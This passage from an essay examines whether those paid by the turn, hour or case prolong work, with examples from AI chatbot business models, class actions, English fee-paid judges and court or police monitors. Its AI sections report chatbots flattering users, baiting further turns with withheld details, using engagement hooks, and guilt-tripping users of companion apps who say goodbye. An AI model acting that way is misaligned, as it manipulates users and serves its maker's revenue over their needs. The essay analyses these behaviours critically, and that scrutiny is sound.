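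A pooled fund would not by itself have solved METR's problem, since a developer could still respond to criticism by restricting access. Koivula and Tlaie therefore also call for a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and for sanctions against companies that retaliate. They would also rotate assessors off each company after a set period. This would give assessors less reason to please any one developer, but each replacement would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

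## When does the maker of an AI assistant gain from an unfinished answer?

The maker of an AI assistant gains from an unfinished answer if the user's next message brings in more money than it costs to answer, or if it makes the user more likely to come back. Both depend on how the maker charges, which may vary within one company. OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT, shows adverts to people who pay little or nothing, and charges software developers by the amount of text its models process.

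### Subscriptions

A flat subscription brings in the same amount however much the subscriber chats, so an extra turn only adds cost. That cost grows during a conversation, because the model processes everything written so far before each new reply. If each exchange adds 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model processes about 500 in a one-turn conversation and about 27,500 over ten turns, although providers can save some of this work by storing earlier results. *Asking Forever* (Coalson, Fang and Hong, 2026) uses the term "turn amplification" for conversations that continue after the assistant should have fully answered the question. The paper treats it as a threat to the company running the model, which pays for the extra turns.

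A subscriber who stays is still worth far more than a turn costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscriber pays $20 a month and has a 90% chance of renewing each month, so the average stay is ten months. If chattier replies raised that chance to 91%, the average stay would be just over eleven months and the company would collect about $22 more. At a cent a turn, that would pay for about 2,200 extra turns. A flat subscription therefore discourages needless turns only when they do little to build a habit that keeps people subscribed.

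### Advertising

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to show adverts below answers, initially to adults in the United States on the free plan or on Go, which costs $8 a month. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had previously called advertising a "last resort".

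When an advertiser pays per view, every further answer that carries an advert brings in money. The Next Web reports that a leaked sales document from late March offered 1,000 views for as little as $15, or 1.5 cents each, down from 6 cents at launch. Suppose a turn costs half a cent to answer and one answer in five carries an advert. At the launch price, the average turn would bring in 1.2 cents, a profit of 0.7 cents. At the lower price, it would bring in 0.3 cents, a loss of 0.2 cents. So a fall in advertising prices can remove the maker's financial interest in an extra turn without any change to the product.

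OpenAI has since begun charging per click as well, and advertisers can now ask it to aim for purchases or sign-ups. Its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3–5 a click, though an auction sets the actual price. A $3 click earns OpenAI the same amount as 200 views at $15 per thousand. OpenAI may therefore gain more from a short conversation that ends with a click through to the advertiser's site than from a long one with no click.

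The maker of an AI assistant could earn money from an unfinished answer if it left a shopper unsure enough to click on the advert below it. OpenAI promises that adverts do not influence answers. Researchers could check this by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without adverts, and comparing how complete the answers are.

People on the free plan can also opt out of adverts in exchange for fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. The lower limit makes financial sense, since a free user who sees no adverts brings in no revenue to cover the cost of each reply.

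### Billing by length and by resolved case

Software developers who build on a model usually pay per token, so the provider earns more from a longer answer. Splitting an answer across two requests also costs the developer more, because the second request includes the first half as input.

Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, pointed out that a provider could also report more tokens than the model used, and the customer could not prove it. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so a long word might be one token or three, and the customer sees only the finished word. To demonstrate the problem, they built an algorithm that would let a provider overcharge substantially without arousing suspicion. They did not accuse any provider of doing this.

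They proposed charging per character instead. Anyone can count the characters in an answer, so the provider would no longer gain by miscounting, but it would still earn more by writing longer answers. Business customers are harder to exploit with padding than someone chatting on a phone, because they can cap the length of answers, compare bills between providers and move to a cheaper one.

In customer service, the maker of an AI assistant can gain instead from resolving the customer's question. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, sells an AI agent called Fin that answers questions from its clients' customers. In 2025, Intercom's published price was $0.99 per resolution. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer was satisfactory or left without asking for more help.

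The second part of that definition gives Intercom an interest in ending conversations early, because it earns the full fee for an unfinished answer if the customer gives up and nothing if the customer persists. Suppose that out of 1,000 customers, 450 confirm that Fin helped, 250 leave without replying and 300 ask for a person. Intercom would charge for 700 resolutions, or $693. If 100 of the silent customers had given up, $99 of that would be for problems that Fin never solved.

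Silence is ambiguous because satisfied people also tend to leave without saying so. The client could learn more by checking how many silent customers contact it again about the same problem within a week. It has good reason to check, because it pays the fee and loses the customers who give up.

### What OpenAI says it measures

Several months before it announced adverts, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it did not judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks. It said it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also started reminding people to take a break during long sessions. But OpenAI said it did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful. In its January 2026 advertising principles, it wrote, "We do not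 optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

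This target does not contradict OpenAI's public statements, because the number of daily users can rise while each person spends less time chatting. If everyone used ChatGPT every other day, for example, one extra visit per person every 40 days would be enough to reach the target. OpenAI's promise limits how far it can encourage another turn in a conversation, but does not cover return visits, which OpenAI had openly said it tracked.

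The promise about time may also become harder to keep as adverts bring in more money. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) considered it the least secure of OpenAI's advertising promises. Outsiders would need to know which measures OpenAI uses to decide whether to release an update to assess the promise properly.

### Flattery and the next visit

Return visits seem to have affected such a decision in one well-documented case. In April 2025, OpenAI was choosing between several updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It gave the best candidates to small groups of users in an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, but OpenAI released it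 on 25 April.

Users complained immediately. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI admitted that it released the update because users who tested it liked it, even though some of its own experts felt that something was slightly off. It also said that these experts had not explicitly flagged sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). This is hard to reconcile with the Times report, in which three employees said that the tone team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy.

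Ratings helped make HH flattering, and the A/B tests then helped it get selected. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting a flattering assistant. The case is weaker as evidence about return visits alone, because users also said they preferred HH, which might have misled even a company with no interest in engagement.

A maker's interest in return visits can lead its assistant to settle questions too early rather than keep them open. For example, an assistant may flatter a user by telling them their café has potential. This settles the question in the user's favour, and the maker benefits when the pleased user returns.

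OpenAI later faced the same pressure when it made its model less flattering. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was also better at recognising people in distress, but some users found it cold. Turley wrote in the October message that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. That month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Customers can now choose its personality. The change respects what many adults want and also brings people back, so it is hard to tell which reason mattered more to OpenAI.

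Some users keep returning even though they know the validation has drawbacks. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 adults in the United States who used AI models for emotional support at least once a week, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Participants valued being able to talk without judgment when therapy was too expensive or friends seemed tired of listening, but they also described becoming dependent on one-sided reassurance. The study recruited only people who already used AI this way, so it can't show how common the problem is.

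### Withholding and the next message

A maker can also get another message from a user by leaving something out of an answer. On 3 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. Within days, users were complaining about answers that ended like gossip-site headlines. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a Reddit discussion from 7 March in which a user had asked ChatGPT about wolf cuts, a shaggy, layered hairstyle. The answer ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake" that stylists make and that can ruin the cut, but the user had to ask what it was.

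Other endings were closer to ordinary offers of help. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes asking what a heart valve replacement was and getting a complete answer. ChatGPT ended the answer by offering to explain what the operation feels like, how risky it is, what the survival rates are and which famous people have had one, adding that there were "quite a few". The writer then spent half an hour reading about celebrities.

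OpenAI corrected ChatGPT's teaser-style follow-ups in mid-March. Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT’s Teaser-Style Follow-Ups* reports that some users said they had stopped using ChatGPT because of them. According to TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business*, OpenAI promised less "teaser-style phrasing" in its release notes and gave examples such as "You'll never believe…".

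Many people suspected that OpenAI had trained its models to bait users with teasers. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a personal post by someone about to join Apollo Research, argues that the more likely cause was the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation in its product. The author asked OpenAI's GPT-5 models, without a system prompt, "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced teasers in ChatGPT. None of the 450 answers contained one. If the true rate had been even 1%, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 1%.

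The author then gave varied everyday requests to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, again without a system prompt. The author found no teasers in the 864 answers, overruling an automated judge that had flagged three. The timing also suggested that the teasers came from the system prompt. Several models in ChatGPT seemed to have started producing them at the same time, and the author could still get one on 16 March but not on 17 March. A company can change a shared instruction overnight much more easily than it can retrain several models.

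The explanation is plausible but not proven. The author inferred from social media posts when the teasers began, and did not test whether adding ChatGPT's instructions back would make the teasers return. OpenAI's notes described an update to a single model, which fits less well with a shared instruction being the cause. The author also accepts that training may have made the models unusually likely to produce teasers when an instruction encouraged them.

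If the system prompt caused the teasers, someone at OpenAI wrote the words responsible, but not necessarily for that purpose. An instruction to avoid abrupt endings might have had the same effect. There seems to be no public evidence of a commercial motive, though one was easy to suspect because OpenAI had announced adverts less than two months earlier.

The episode was short partly because a teaser is easy to notice. Clients usually can't tell whether an adviser has held something back, but ChatGPT's users could see it in the answers. Less obvious omissions, such as answers that stop after three of five steps, might have continued much longer.

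### How common are these tactics?

The same tests suggest training does affect how often a model makes ordinary offers of further help. With no system prompt, some models made these offers more than ten times as often as others.

| Model | Answers tested | Share offering extra help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% |
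| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% |

GPT-5.3 Chat made offers about as often as Anthropic's models and far less often than OpenAI's smaller models, so how each company earns its money does not fully explain the differences.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, measured a broader category called engagement hooks, which are tactics that extend the conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. They gave 26 models opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, many of them casual or personal, and again used no system prompt. Grok-4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the lowest rate of hooks. Claude Opus 4.6 used them in 36.3% of the responses checked for this behaviour, though it had produced no teasers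 in the earlier test. The two results are compatible because a warm invitation to come back counts as a hook but not as a teaser, and people chatting about their lives probably receive more such invitations than people asking for instructions.

These percentages depend heavily on which model judges the responses. Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, found hooks in 49.3% of all responses, while GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3%. In a separate check of 20 responses, pairs of people agreed on 19. Claude matched the human verdicts 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%, so the lower figure is probably closer to what people would report. Slightly rewording the user's message also changed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons. The rates overstate how often hooks occur in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that had led older models to misbehave.

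Hooks seem to matter more as a conversation continues. Huang and colleagues also searched for real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine but a later one broke one of their rules. Hooks accounted for 126 of the 273 violations they found this way, more than any other behaviour.

EUDAIMONIA also offers some evidence about OpenAI's models after the company turned to advertising. Across all nine behaviours in the benchmark, which include flattery and pretending to have feelings, GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 34.5% of checks, GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026) in 27.2%, and GPT-6 Astra (released in September) in 19.2%. OpenAI's models therefore improved overall while its advertising business was growing. However, the tests excluded ChatGPT's system prompt, the likely source of the March teasers, so they would miss any changes to that prompt.

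When users bring a well-defined task, models usually finish it quickly. Coalson and colleagues gave four open models everyday requests and school mathematics problems. After each reply, another model judged whether it had fully addressed the original question, correctly or not. If it hadn't, the judging model continued the conversation as the user. The unmodified models averaged 1.0 to 1.1 turns. These models were fairly small and not part of a consumer product, and most of the questions could be answered in one reply. The result suggests that training a model to converse doesn't inevitably produce needless turns, but it reveals little about how a commercial assistant handles a long personal conversation.

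The strongest evidence of seemingly deliberate attempts to keep users talking comes from companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner. In *Emotional manipulation by AI companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. The companion answered more than a third of them with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. An increase that large is possible partly because people normally write very little after saying goodbye.

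People stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The same replies also made people more likely to say they would leave the app, so a company that uses these replies gains a few more messages now but risks losing the customer. Whether the company benefits overall depends on its business model. A subscription app pays for the extra messages and loses income when a customer leaves, so guilt-tripping looks like a poor strategy unless it also persuades people to stay subscribed.

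### When a follow-up offer helps

OpenAI argues that its interests match those of its users, because people who find ChatGPT helpful will want it to do more for them and will subscribe. The argument has some merit, since an offer of more information can be useful. A person who has just learned that they need a heart valve replacement may well want the survival rates and not think to ask. Even the TechRadar writer, who found the constant offers annoying, still sometimes asks for suggestions. The argument is strongest when people can tell whether they have been helped, as with code that runs or a booking that goes through. It is weaker for advice, where people may return because they liked the answer.

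Some answers should also remain unfinished. OpenAI says that when someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the options instead of deciding for them. This takes more turns than a yes or no, and most people would probably consider it better advice. The number of turns therefore doesn't show whether a maker is prolonging conversations or taking its users' problems seriously.

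A better way to distinguish them is to look at what the assistant leaves for later. An answer about a haircut should include a common mistake that could ruin it, so mentioning the mistake without naming it serves only to get another message. When the assistant offers to find a local stylist, it is proposing new work that the user may not want. Users can reduce such offers, though not always easily. The TechRadar writer found a switch for follow-up suggestions in ChatGPT's mobile app but not in the web version, where a written instruction reduced the suggestions but didn't stop them.

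Makers could test whether their offers help users by showing the offers to a randomly chosen half of them. If the offers are useful, those users should complete more of what they came to do than the other half, and fewer of them should return with a question that the first answer should have covered. If those users only send more messages, the offers benefit the maker, at least where it earns money from each message.

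## Did disputes last longer when lawyers, judges and monitors were paid by the hour or the case?

The most direct evidence on whether hourly pay prolongs disputes comes from American class actions, in which a lawyer sues on behalf of a large group of people who may each have lost only a little. Someone with $50 at stake has little reason to check the lawyer's work, so the lawyer largely controls when the case settles. A judge must approve both the settlement and the lawyer's fee.

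Judges usually set the fee either by awarding the lawyer a percentage of the settlement or by multiplying the hours worked by the going local rate (the lodestar method). In *The Impact of Attorney Compensation on the Timing of Settlements*, Helland and Klick (2006) asked whether lawyers who expected hourly fees took longer to settle.

### Why an hourly lawyer would wait

An hourly lawyer profits from each extra hour of negotiation if the court's rate is higher than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose the court pays $300 an hour and other work pays $200. Another 100 hours of negotiation then leaves the lawyer $10,000 better off, even if the defendant made a fair offer on the first day. A lawyer who gets 25% of the settlement gives up $20,000 of other work for the same 100 hours, and breaks even only if those hours add $80,000 to the settlement.

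Lawyers paid a percentage should therefore settle at different times from lawyers paid by the hour. Helland and Klick rely on a 1992 model by the economist Kathryn Spier for the percentage lawyers. When negotiating is expensive, the plaintiff's side will accept less money to finish early, and this discount shrinks as less negotiation remains. Their settlements should be common at first, become rarer, and then jump just before the trial, because a trial costs more than negotiating. An hourly lawyer has no reason to offer the early discount and should wait until the trial is about to start.

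A trial would bring in still more hours, but a class-action lawyer who loses gets no fee. Let S be the fees earned before trial, L the fees the trial itself would bring, and p the chance of winning. A lawyer who settles keeps S, while one who goes to trial can expect p(S + L). The trial is worthwhile only if

S < p(S + L)

Subtracting pS from both sides gives S(1 − p) < pL, and dividing both sides by L(1 − p) gives

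S/L < p/(1 − p)

If the chance of winning is 50%, the trial has to pay more than all the negotiation that came before it, which it rarely would. In Helland and Klick's data, negotiations lasted 896 days on average and trials 9.5 days. A lawyer who had billed 1,000 hours before the trial and expected to bill 200 during it would need more than an 83% chance of winning.

A lawyer paid by the hour therefore gains by delaying a settlement but not by refusing one. Just before trial, the lawyer should take almost any offer the judge is likely to approve, because the fee doesn't depend on how much the class receives.

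### What happened in four federal districts

Helland and Klick used records of 408 class actions that ended between July 1992 and June 1994 in four federal districts, in Pennsylvania, Florida, Illinois and California. They used the share of cases in which the local court office had set fees by the hour, because they could not observe what each lawyer expected to earn. That share averaged 38% and ranged from zero in two small offices to 59% in the busiest.

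They then estimated how the chance of settling changed as the trial approached. The two main coefficients were 0.087 for the number of months remaining before trial, and −0.156 for that number multiplied by the office's hourly share. The table converts these into the effect of being one month further from trial.

| Share of cases with hourly fees | Chance of settling with one more month to go |
|---|---|
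| None | 9% higher |
| 38% (the average) | 3% higher |
| 59% (the busiest office) | About the same |
| 100% (no office in the data) | 7% lower |

Where judges never used hourly fees, cases were more likely to settle when the trial was still far off, as Spier's model predicts. This pattern weakened as judges used hourly fees more often, and it disappeared in the busiest office. Helland and Klick conclude that hourly lawyers "systematically delay settlement to accrue additional fees".

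That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The data support a weaker tendency to settle early, but settlements become more likely as the trial approaches only when the estimates are extended to a court that always pays by the hour, and none of the offices came close to that. The key coefficient was also statistically significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone could produce an estimate this large nearly one time in ten. The sample had only eleven offices, and standard errors based on so few groups tend to be too small, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

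A second version of the analysis, which divided cases by whether the trial was less than twelve or less than six months away, gave firmer results. Cases in offices with more hourly fees were less likely to settle once the trial was within a year, but this effect almost vanished in the last six months. Both estimates were significant at the 5% level. This fits the theory that hourly lawyers hold out until late in the case.

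Judges had set a trial date in only about 17% of the sample, so the comparison depends on a small number of cases. Judges may also set a date because the two sides are deadlocked, or postpone one because the sides are close to a deal. Helland and Klick tried to allow for postponements, and the result barely changed.

Nobody assigned the fee methods at random. A court that prefers hourly fees may also have slower judges or more complicated cases, and either could delay settlements. Helland and Klick controlled for the type of case and for several events during it, such as a ruling that the plaintiffs could not sue as a class. In their main comparison, they also looked at how settlement changes as the trial approaches. A court that is slow throughout would not by itself produce the pattern they found, but differences between courts that matter mostly near a trial could.

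Judges could prevent the delay by refusing to pay for unnecessary hours. Helland and Klick doubt that judges often do this, because examining a bill adds to their workload and hardly anyone objects if they approve it. In other research, Helland and Klick found that judges in busier courts examined fees less closely. In the earlier inequality for profitable delay, the lawyer's chance of being caught is therefore low when the judge is busy.

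Helland and Tabarrok (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, found a similar effect in American personal-injury cases, where hourly fees lengthened the time to settlement and encouraged weaker lawsuits. Lawyers in these cases usually charge either by the hour or a contingency fee, which is a share of the winnings and nothing if the client loses. Helland and Tabarrok compared states in 1992 and followed medical malpractice claims in Florida before and after a new law limited contingency fees. Hourly lawyers get paid even if they lose, so they have less reason than contingency-fee lawyers to turn down a case that will probably fail.

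The Florida comparison has an advantage over the class-action study because the change in fees came from a legislature rather than the habits of individual courts. It would still be misleading if something else that affects settlements changed in Florida at about the same time. The two studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone, although Eric Helland worked on both.

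### A faster settlement may be a worse one

Calandrillo and colleagues (2024) argue that contingency fees encourage lawyers to settle cases that their clients would do better to take to trial. Suppose a defendant offers $90,000, and a trial would bring in $150,000 on average but take up $25,000 worth of the lawyer's time. A lawyer on a one-third share would get $30,000 by settling. A trial would bring the lawyer $50,000 on average, or $25,000 after subtracting the value of that time, so the lawyer prefers to settle. The client would get $60,000 from the settlement, but $100,000 on average from a trial.

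This interest in settling early complicates the class-action results. Helland and Klick treat the percentage lawyers' timing as normal and the hourly lawyers as late. But some percentage lawyers may have settled too early, in which case part of the gap between the two groups is not wasteful delay. Comparing what class members received could help separate these explanations, but Helland and Klick's estimates cover only timing. If hourly lawyers' later settlements were no larger than earlier ones in similar cases, the extra months probably achieved little.

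### Judges who lived on court fees

Until the nineteenth century, English judges earned much of their income from fees that litigants paid for each case. Several royal courts could hear the same kinds of dispute, and the person bringing the lawsuit chose between them. Judges therefore earned more when their court attracted more cases.

Klerman (2007), in *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law*, argues that paying judges by the case led them to favour plaintiffs. Plaintiffs chose where to sue, so a court gained no business by pleasing defendants. Courts took on new kinds of case, made their procedures cheaper and faster, and developed rules that made it harder for defendants to win. Parliament and Chancery, a separate royal court, limited this bias.

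Adam Smith had described the same competition in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) and approved of it. Each court tried to attract as much business as it could, and some used legal fictions to do so. The Court of King's Bench was meant to try criminals, but it accepted civil disputes if the plaintiff pretended that the defendant had committed a trespass or other misdemeanour. The Court of Exchequer, which collected the king's revenue, heard ordinary debt cases if the plaintiff claimed that the unpaid debt left him unable to pay the king. Smith thought the courts competed through "superior dispatch and impartiality", and that this rivalry had helped to make English justice admirable.

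Klerman accepts that the courts became faster but not that they became more impartial. Plaintiffs who choose the court have reason to prefer one that slightly favors them to one that is perfectly fair. Smith and Klerman therefore agree that judges who earned a fee for each case competed to resolve cases quickly, and any harm fell on the defendants.

Other writers disagreed even about that. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that judges made procedures slow and complicated to collect more fees. This would make sense if a court charged for each step in a case, since the fee would then work like payment per round. Smith saw the same danger in paying clerks and attorneys by the page, as European courts commonly did. The courts set a minimum number of lines per page and words per line, so the clerks and attorneys used far more words than they needed. Smith also warned that if judges' pay came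 from a tax on court documents, they might be tempted to require more documents.

Klerman tested the theory that fees made judges favour plaintiffs. Parliament began to take the fees away from judges in 1799, so any such bias should have weakened afterwards. Klerman assembled three new sets of data on judges' decisions before and after the change, and the results were consistent with this prediction. Several well-known rules that protect defendants also date from the nineteenth century, including one that prevented workers from suing their employer over a fellow worker's carelessness.

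The timing fits, but Britain was also industrialising. Factories and railways led to new kinds of lawsuit and gave employers more reason to want protection from them, so some of those rules might have appeared even if judges had kept their fees. Klerman doesn't present competition as the only cause. Historians disagree about whether fees influenced judges at all. A. W. B. Simpson, a historian of contract law, scoffed at the idea. In 1979, William Landes and Richard Posner predicted from economic theory that judges in this position would favour plaintiffs, but said they knew of no evidence of blatant favouritism in the English courts.

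Judges may still want more cases after the fees end. Klerman and Reilly argue in *Forum Selling* that some modern judges seek extra cases for prestige, to benefit the local area or to help win re-election. When plaintiffs have a wide choice of courts, these judges have a reason to favour plaintiffs. Even a few such judges can have a large effect, because plaintiffs will file in their courts.

### Apple's monitor

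Courts also appoint monitors, who check whether a company or public body is obeying a court order. Monitors are often paid until the court is satisfied, and their own reports influence when that happens.

Apple challenged this arrangement after a judge found in 2013 that it had helped five publishers conspire to raise the price of e-books. The court ordered Apple to improve its antitrust policies and training, and appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to monitor the changes. Apple had to pay his fees, but the US Justice Department and the states that had sued Apple recommended him and approved the terms.

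According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015), Bromwich proposed to charge $1,100 an hour plus a 15% administrative fee, for a total of $1,265. He also proposed $1,025 an hour for a second lawyer with the antitrust expertise he lacked. In his first two weeks, he billed $138,432.40, equivalent to about 109 hours at his $1,265 rate, although some of that may have been for other people's time.

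Apple and Bromwich mainly disagreed over when he should have started. The court had asked him to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, and Apple thought he had little to do until then. Bromwich asked to interview members of Apple's board within six days. He said the trial judge had given him the impression that he should start quickly. Apple asked the court to disqualify him, arguing that his hourly fee gave him a reason to begin early, demand more interviews, widen his role and make the job last longer.

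The appeals court sympathised with part of this complaint, calling the arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". Bromwich negotiated his fee with Apple's opponents, and Apple could object to his conduct only by antagonising someone who worked for the court. But the judges refused to remove him. Any replacement would also be entitled to reasonable pay that grew with the work.

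The court's reasoning makes sense for disqualification, which replaces one person with another, but it doesn't address the problem with the pay rule. If hourly pay gives every monitor an interest in delay, no individual monitor has an unusual conflict, and changing monitors doesn't remove that interest. To change how the monitor was paid, Apple would have had to challenge the terms of the original order, which the court said it had no power to review in that appeal.

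The judges also did not decide whether Bromwich had done unnecessary work. They had refused Apple's request to add his billing records to the case because the trial judge had not seen them. He may have started early because of his hourly fee, the judge's encouragement, or his experience with earlier monitorships, in which the companies had agreed to have him and welcomed him.

Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the decision but put much of the blame on Apple. The order let Apple take any complaint to the plaintiffs within ten days, and then to the trial judge if they could not settle it, but Apple mostly didn't do so. It waited until nearly two months into the monitorship to complain to the judge about the hourly rate, and the judge sent the two sides to a mediator. They apparently agreed on a lower rate, and by the time of the appeal Bromwich was charging $1,000 an hour, about 21% less than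 he had first proposed.

Furman's account suggests that a monitored company can limit the monitor's fees by complaining promptly. But mediation lowered the hourly rate without reducing the number of hours. At $1,000 an hour, a monitor without better-paid work still gains from doing one more interview.

### Oakland's 23 years

American police departments have had monitors for much longer. When the Justice Department or a group of residents sues a city over police abuses, the two sides often agree on reforms that a judge will enforce, commonly in a consent decree. An outside monitor, usually paid by the city, reports to the judge until the judge releases the department.

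Oakland, California, had the longest oversight of any American police department. In 2000, a new officer accused four colleagues, known as the Riders, of beating people and planting evidence. The city settled the resulting lawsuit in 2003 by paying 119 people about $11 million and agreeing to a long list of reforms. According to KTVU's *Oakland police in compliance with all 51 reforms*, the two lawyers who sued the city expected the oversight to last five years at most, but it lasted 23 and cost Oakland roughly $1 million a year.

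Robert Warshaw, a retired police chief, led the monitoring from 2010. He later also became compliance director, a post in which he was supposed to help the department meet the standards he was judging. The court approved his bills every month. Judge Henderson (2017), in *Allen, et al v. City of Oakland, et al*, allowed $45,533.57 for monitoring in January 2017 and $69,170.12 for June. Warshaw's firm also received $12,500 a month for his work as compliance director. This fee was flat, so working longer hours in a month did not increase it, but each extra month of oversight brought in another $12,500.

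Several of Oakland's former police chiefs believed the federal monitor's pay affected his judgment. After the city dismissed Anne Kirkpatrick in 2020, she said she wanted a federal investigation of the monitor. "It's a million-dollar contract. Where is the incentive to find you in compliance?" she asked, according to Police Magazine's *Fired Oakland Chief Wants DOJ Probe of Department's Federal Monitor* (2020). Another former chief, Sean Whent, complained nobody knew what the department had to do to comply.

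LeRonne Armstrong, whom the city dismissed in 2023, made the accusation in a lawsuit. In *Complaint for Damages*, Armstrong (2024) alleged that Warshaw gained personally from finding faults in the department's leadership, because each one justified further supervision. He said the department had been close to leaving oversight when Warshaw announced a new problem and had an outside law firm investigate. The firm's reports criticised Armstrong, who denied any wrongdoing.

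These accusations came from people who had lost their jobs after Warshaw criticised them, so they had their own reasons to blame him. Jim Chanin, one of the lawyers who had sued Oakland, pointed out that Kirkpatrick never formally complained about Warshaw to the court while she was chief. He also argued that the monitoring cost much less than the abuse settlements the city used to pay. In *Oakland Leaders*, an earlier article on the news site Officer.com, Chanin said he had never seen any suggestion that Warshaw was exploiting the contract.

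The department's own conduct can explain much of the delay. KTVU describes how it repeatedly made progress and then became caught up in another scandal. Oakland North's *Oakland police meet 51 settlement goals* (2026) reports that two years before the department complied, the monitor found large disparities in how it disciplined officers. According to LocalWiki's *Negotiated Settlement Agreement*, a different team monitored Oakland from 2003 to 2010, and the court repeatedly extended the deadline during those years. These earlier extensions make it harder to blame Warshaw personally, but they do less to rule out an effect of pay, since the first team would also have lost its work if the oversight had ended.

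The end of the case doesn't fit well with the theory that Warshaw wanted to prolong it at any cost. In May 2026, he reported that the department had met all 51 requirements, including the last three, and he must have known that this could end his job. In September, he reported that it had again fallen short on one of them by completing fewer than 85% of its serious misconduct investigations within 180 days. Some civil rights groups asked for at least another year of oversight. Judge William Orrick ended it anyway on 29 September, according to ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026).

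Warshaw's September report was accurate, since the police chief admitted that the department had slipped, and a monitor who left out the lapse would have been failing at the job. Someone who suspected Warshaw could still see the report as a last attempt to keep the contract. But Orrick showed that the judge, not the monitor, had the final say on when to stop. KQED's *'A New Beginning:' Oakland Police to Exit Federal Oversight After 23 Years* (2026) quotes Orrick as saying that it was important for the court "to get out of the way".

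### Long decrees in other cities

Oakland was an extreme case, but police oversight often lasts longer than planned. iNFOnews' *How federal consent decrees have been used in police reform* reports that some decrees are designed to take five years, while many last a decade or longer. Albuquerque's began in November 2014 and was still in force more than ten years later, when the Justice Department and local officials jointly asked a judge to end it.

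A five-year consent decree for the Los Angeles police began in 2001 and lasted until 2013. Police Magazine's *Who Monitors the Consent Decree Monitors* (2021), an editorial that strongly criticises monitors, also puts some of the blame on judges. According to the editorial, judges tend to be perfectionists who keep adding tasks, and the Los Angeles judge extended the oversight in 2006 after the police had reportedly met 70% of the requirements. Federal judges earn no more when a decree lasts longer, so if they also extend oversight, monitors' pay can't be the whole reason that decrees run late.

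Some of the extra years may also have been worthwhile. The Justice Department cites a 2009 Harvard study, done eight years into the Los Angeles decree, which found that public satisfaction with the police had risen, while serious crime and police use of serious force had fallen. So we can't tell from a decree's length how much of it was unnecessary.

A better test would compare when monitors paid by the hour and monitors paid a fixed total fee report compliance in cities with similar problems. If the hourly monitors reported it later, pay would be a likely reason. A court could also ask a second team that could not take over the contract to assess the same department from the same records. If the regular monitor were consistently harsher than the second team, that would be much better evidence than a chief's complaint, especially if the gap grew when the monitor had no other contract.

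### The Justice Department's rules

In September 2021, Attorney General Merrick Garland approved new rules for monitors of state and local bodies, written mainly with police departments in mind. The Justice Department's *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021) drew on more than 50 meetings with monitors, police chiefs, community leaders and others. The department called for every future decree to include four limits:

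- an annual cap on the monitor's fees, which a judge could adjust according to the city's progress
- a term of two or three years, renewable only after a judge has reviewed the monitor's performance and value for money
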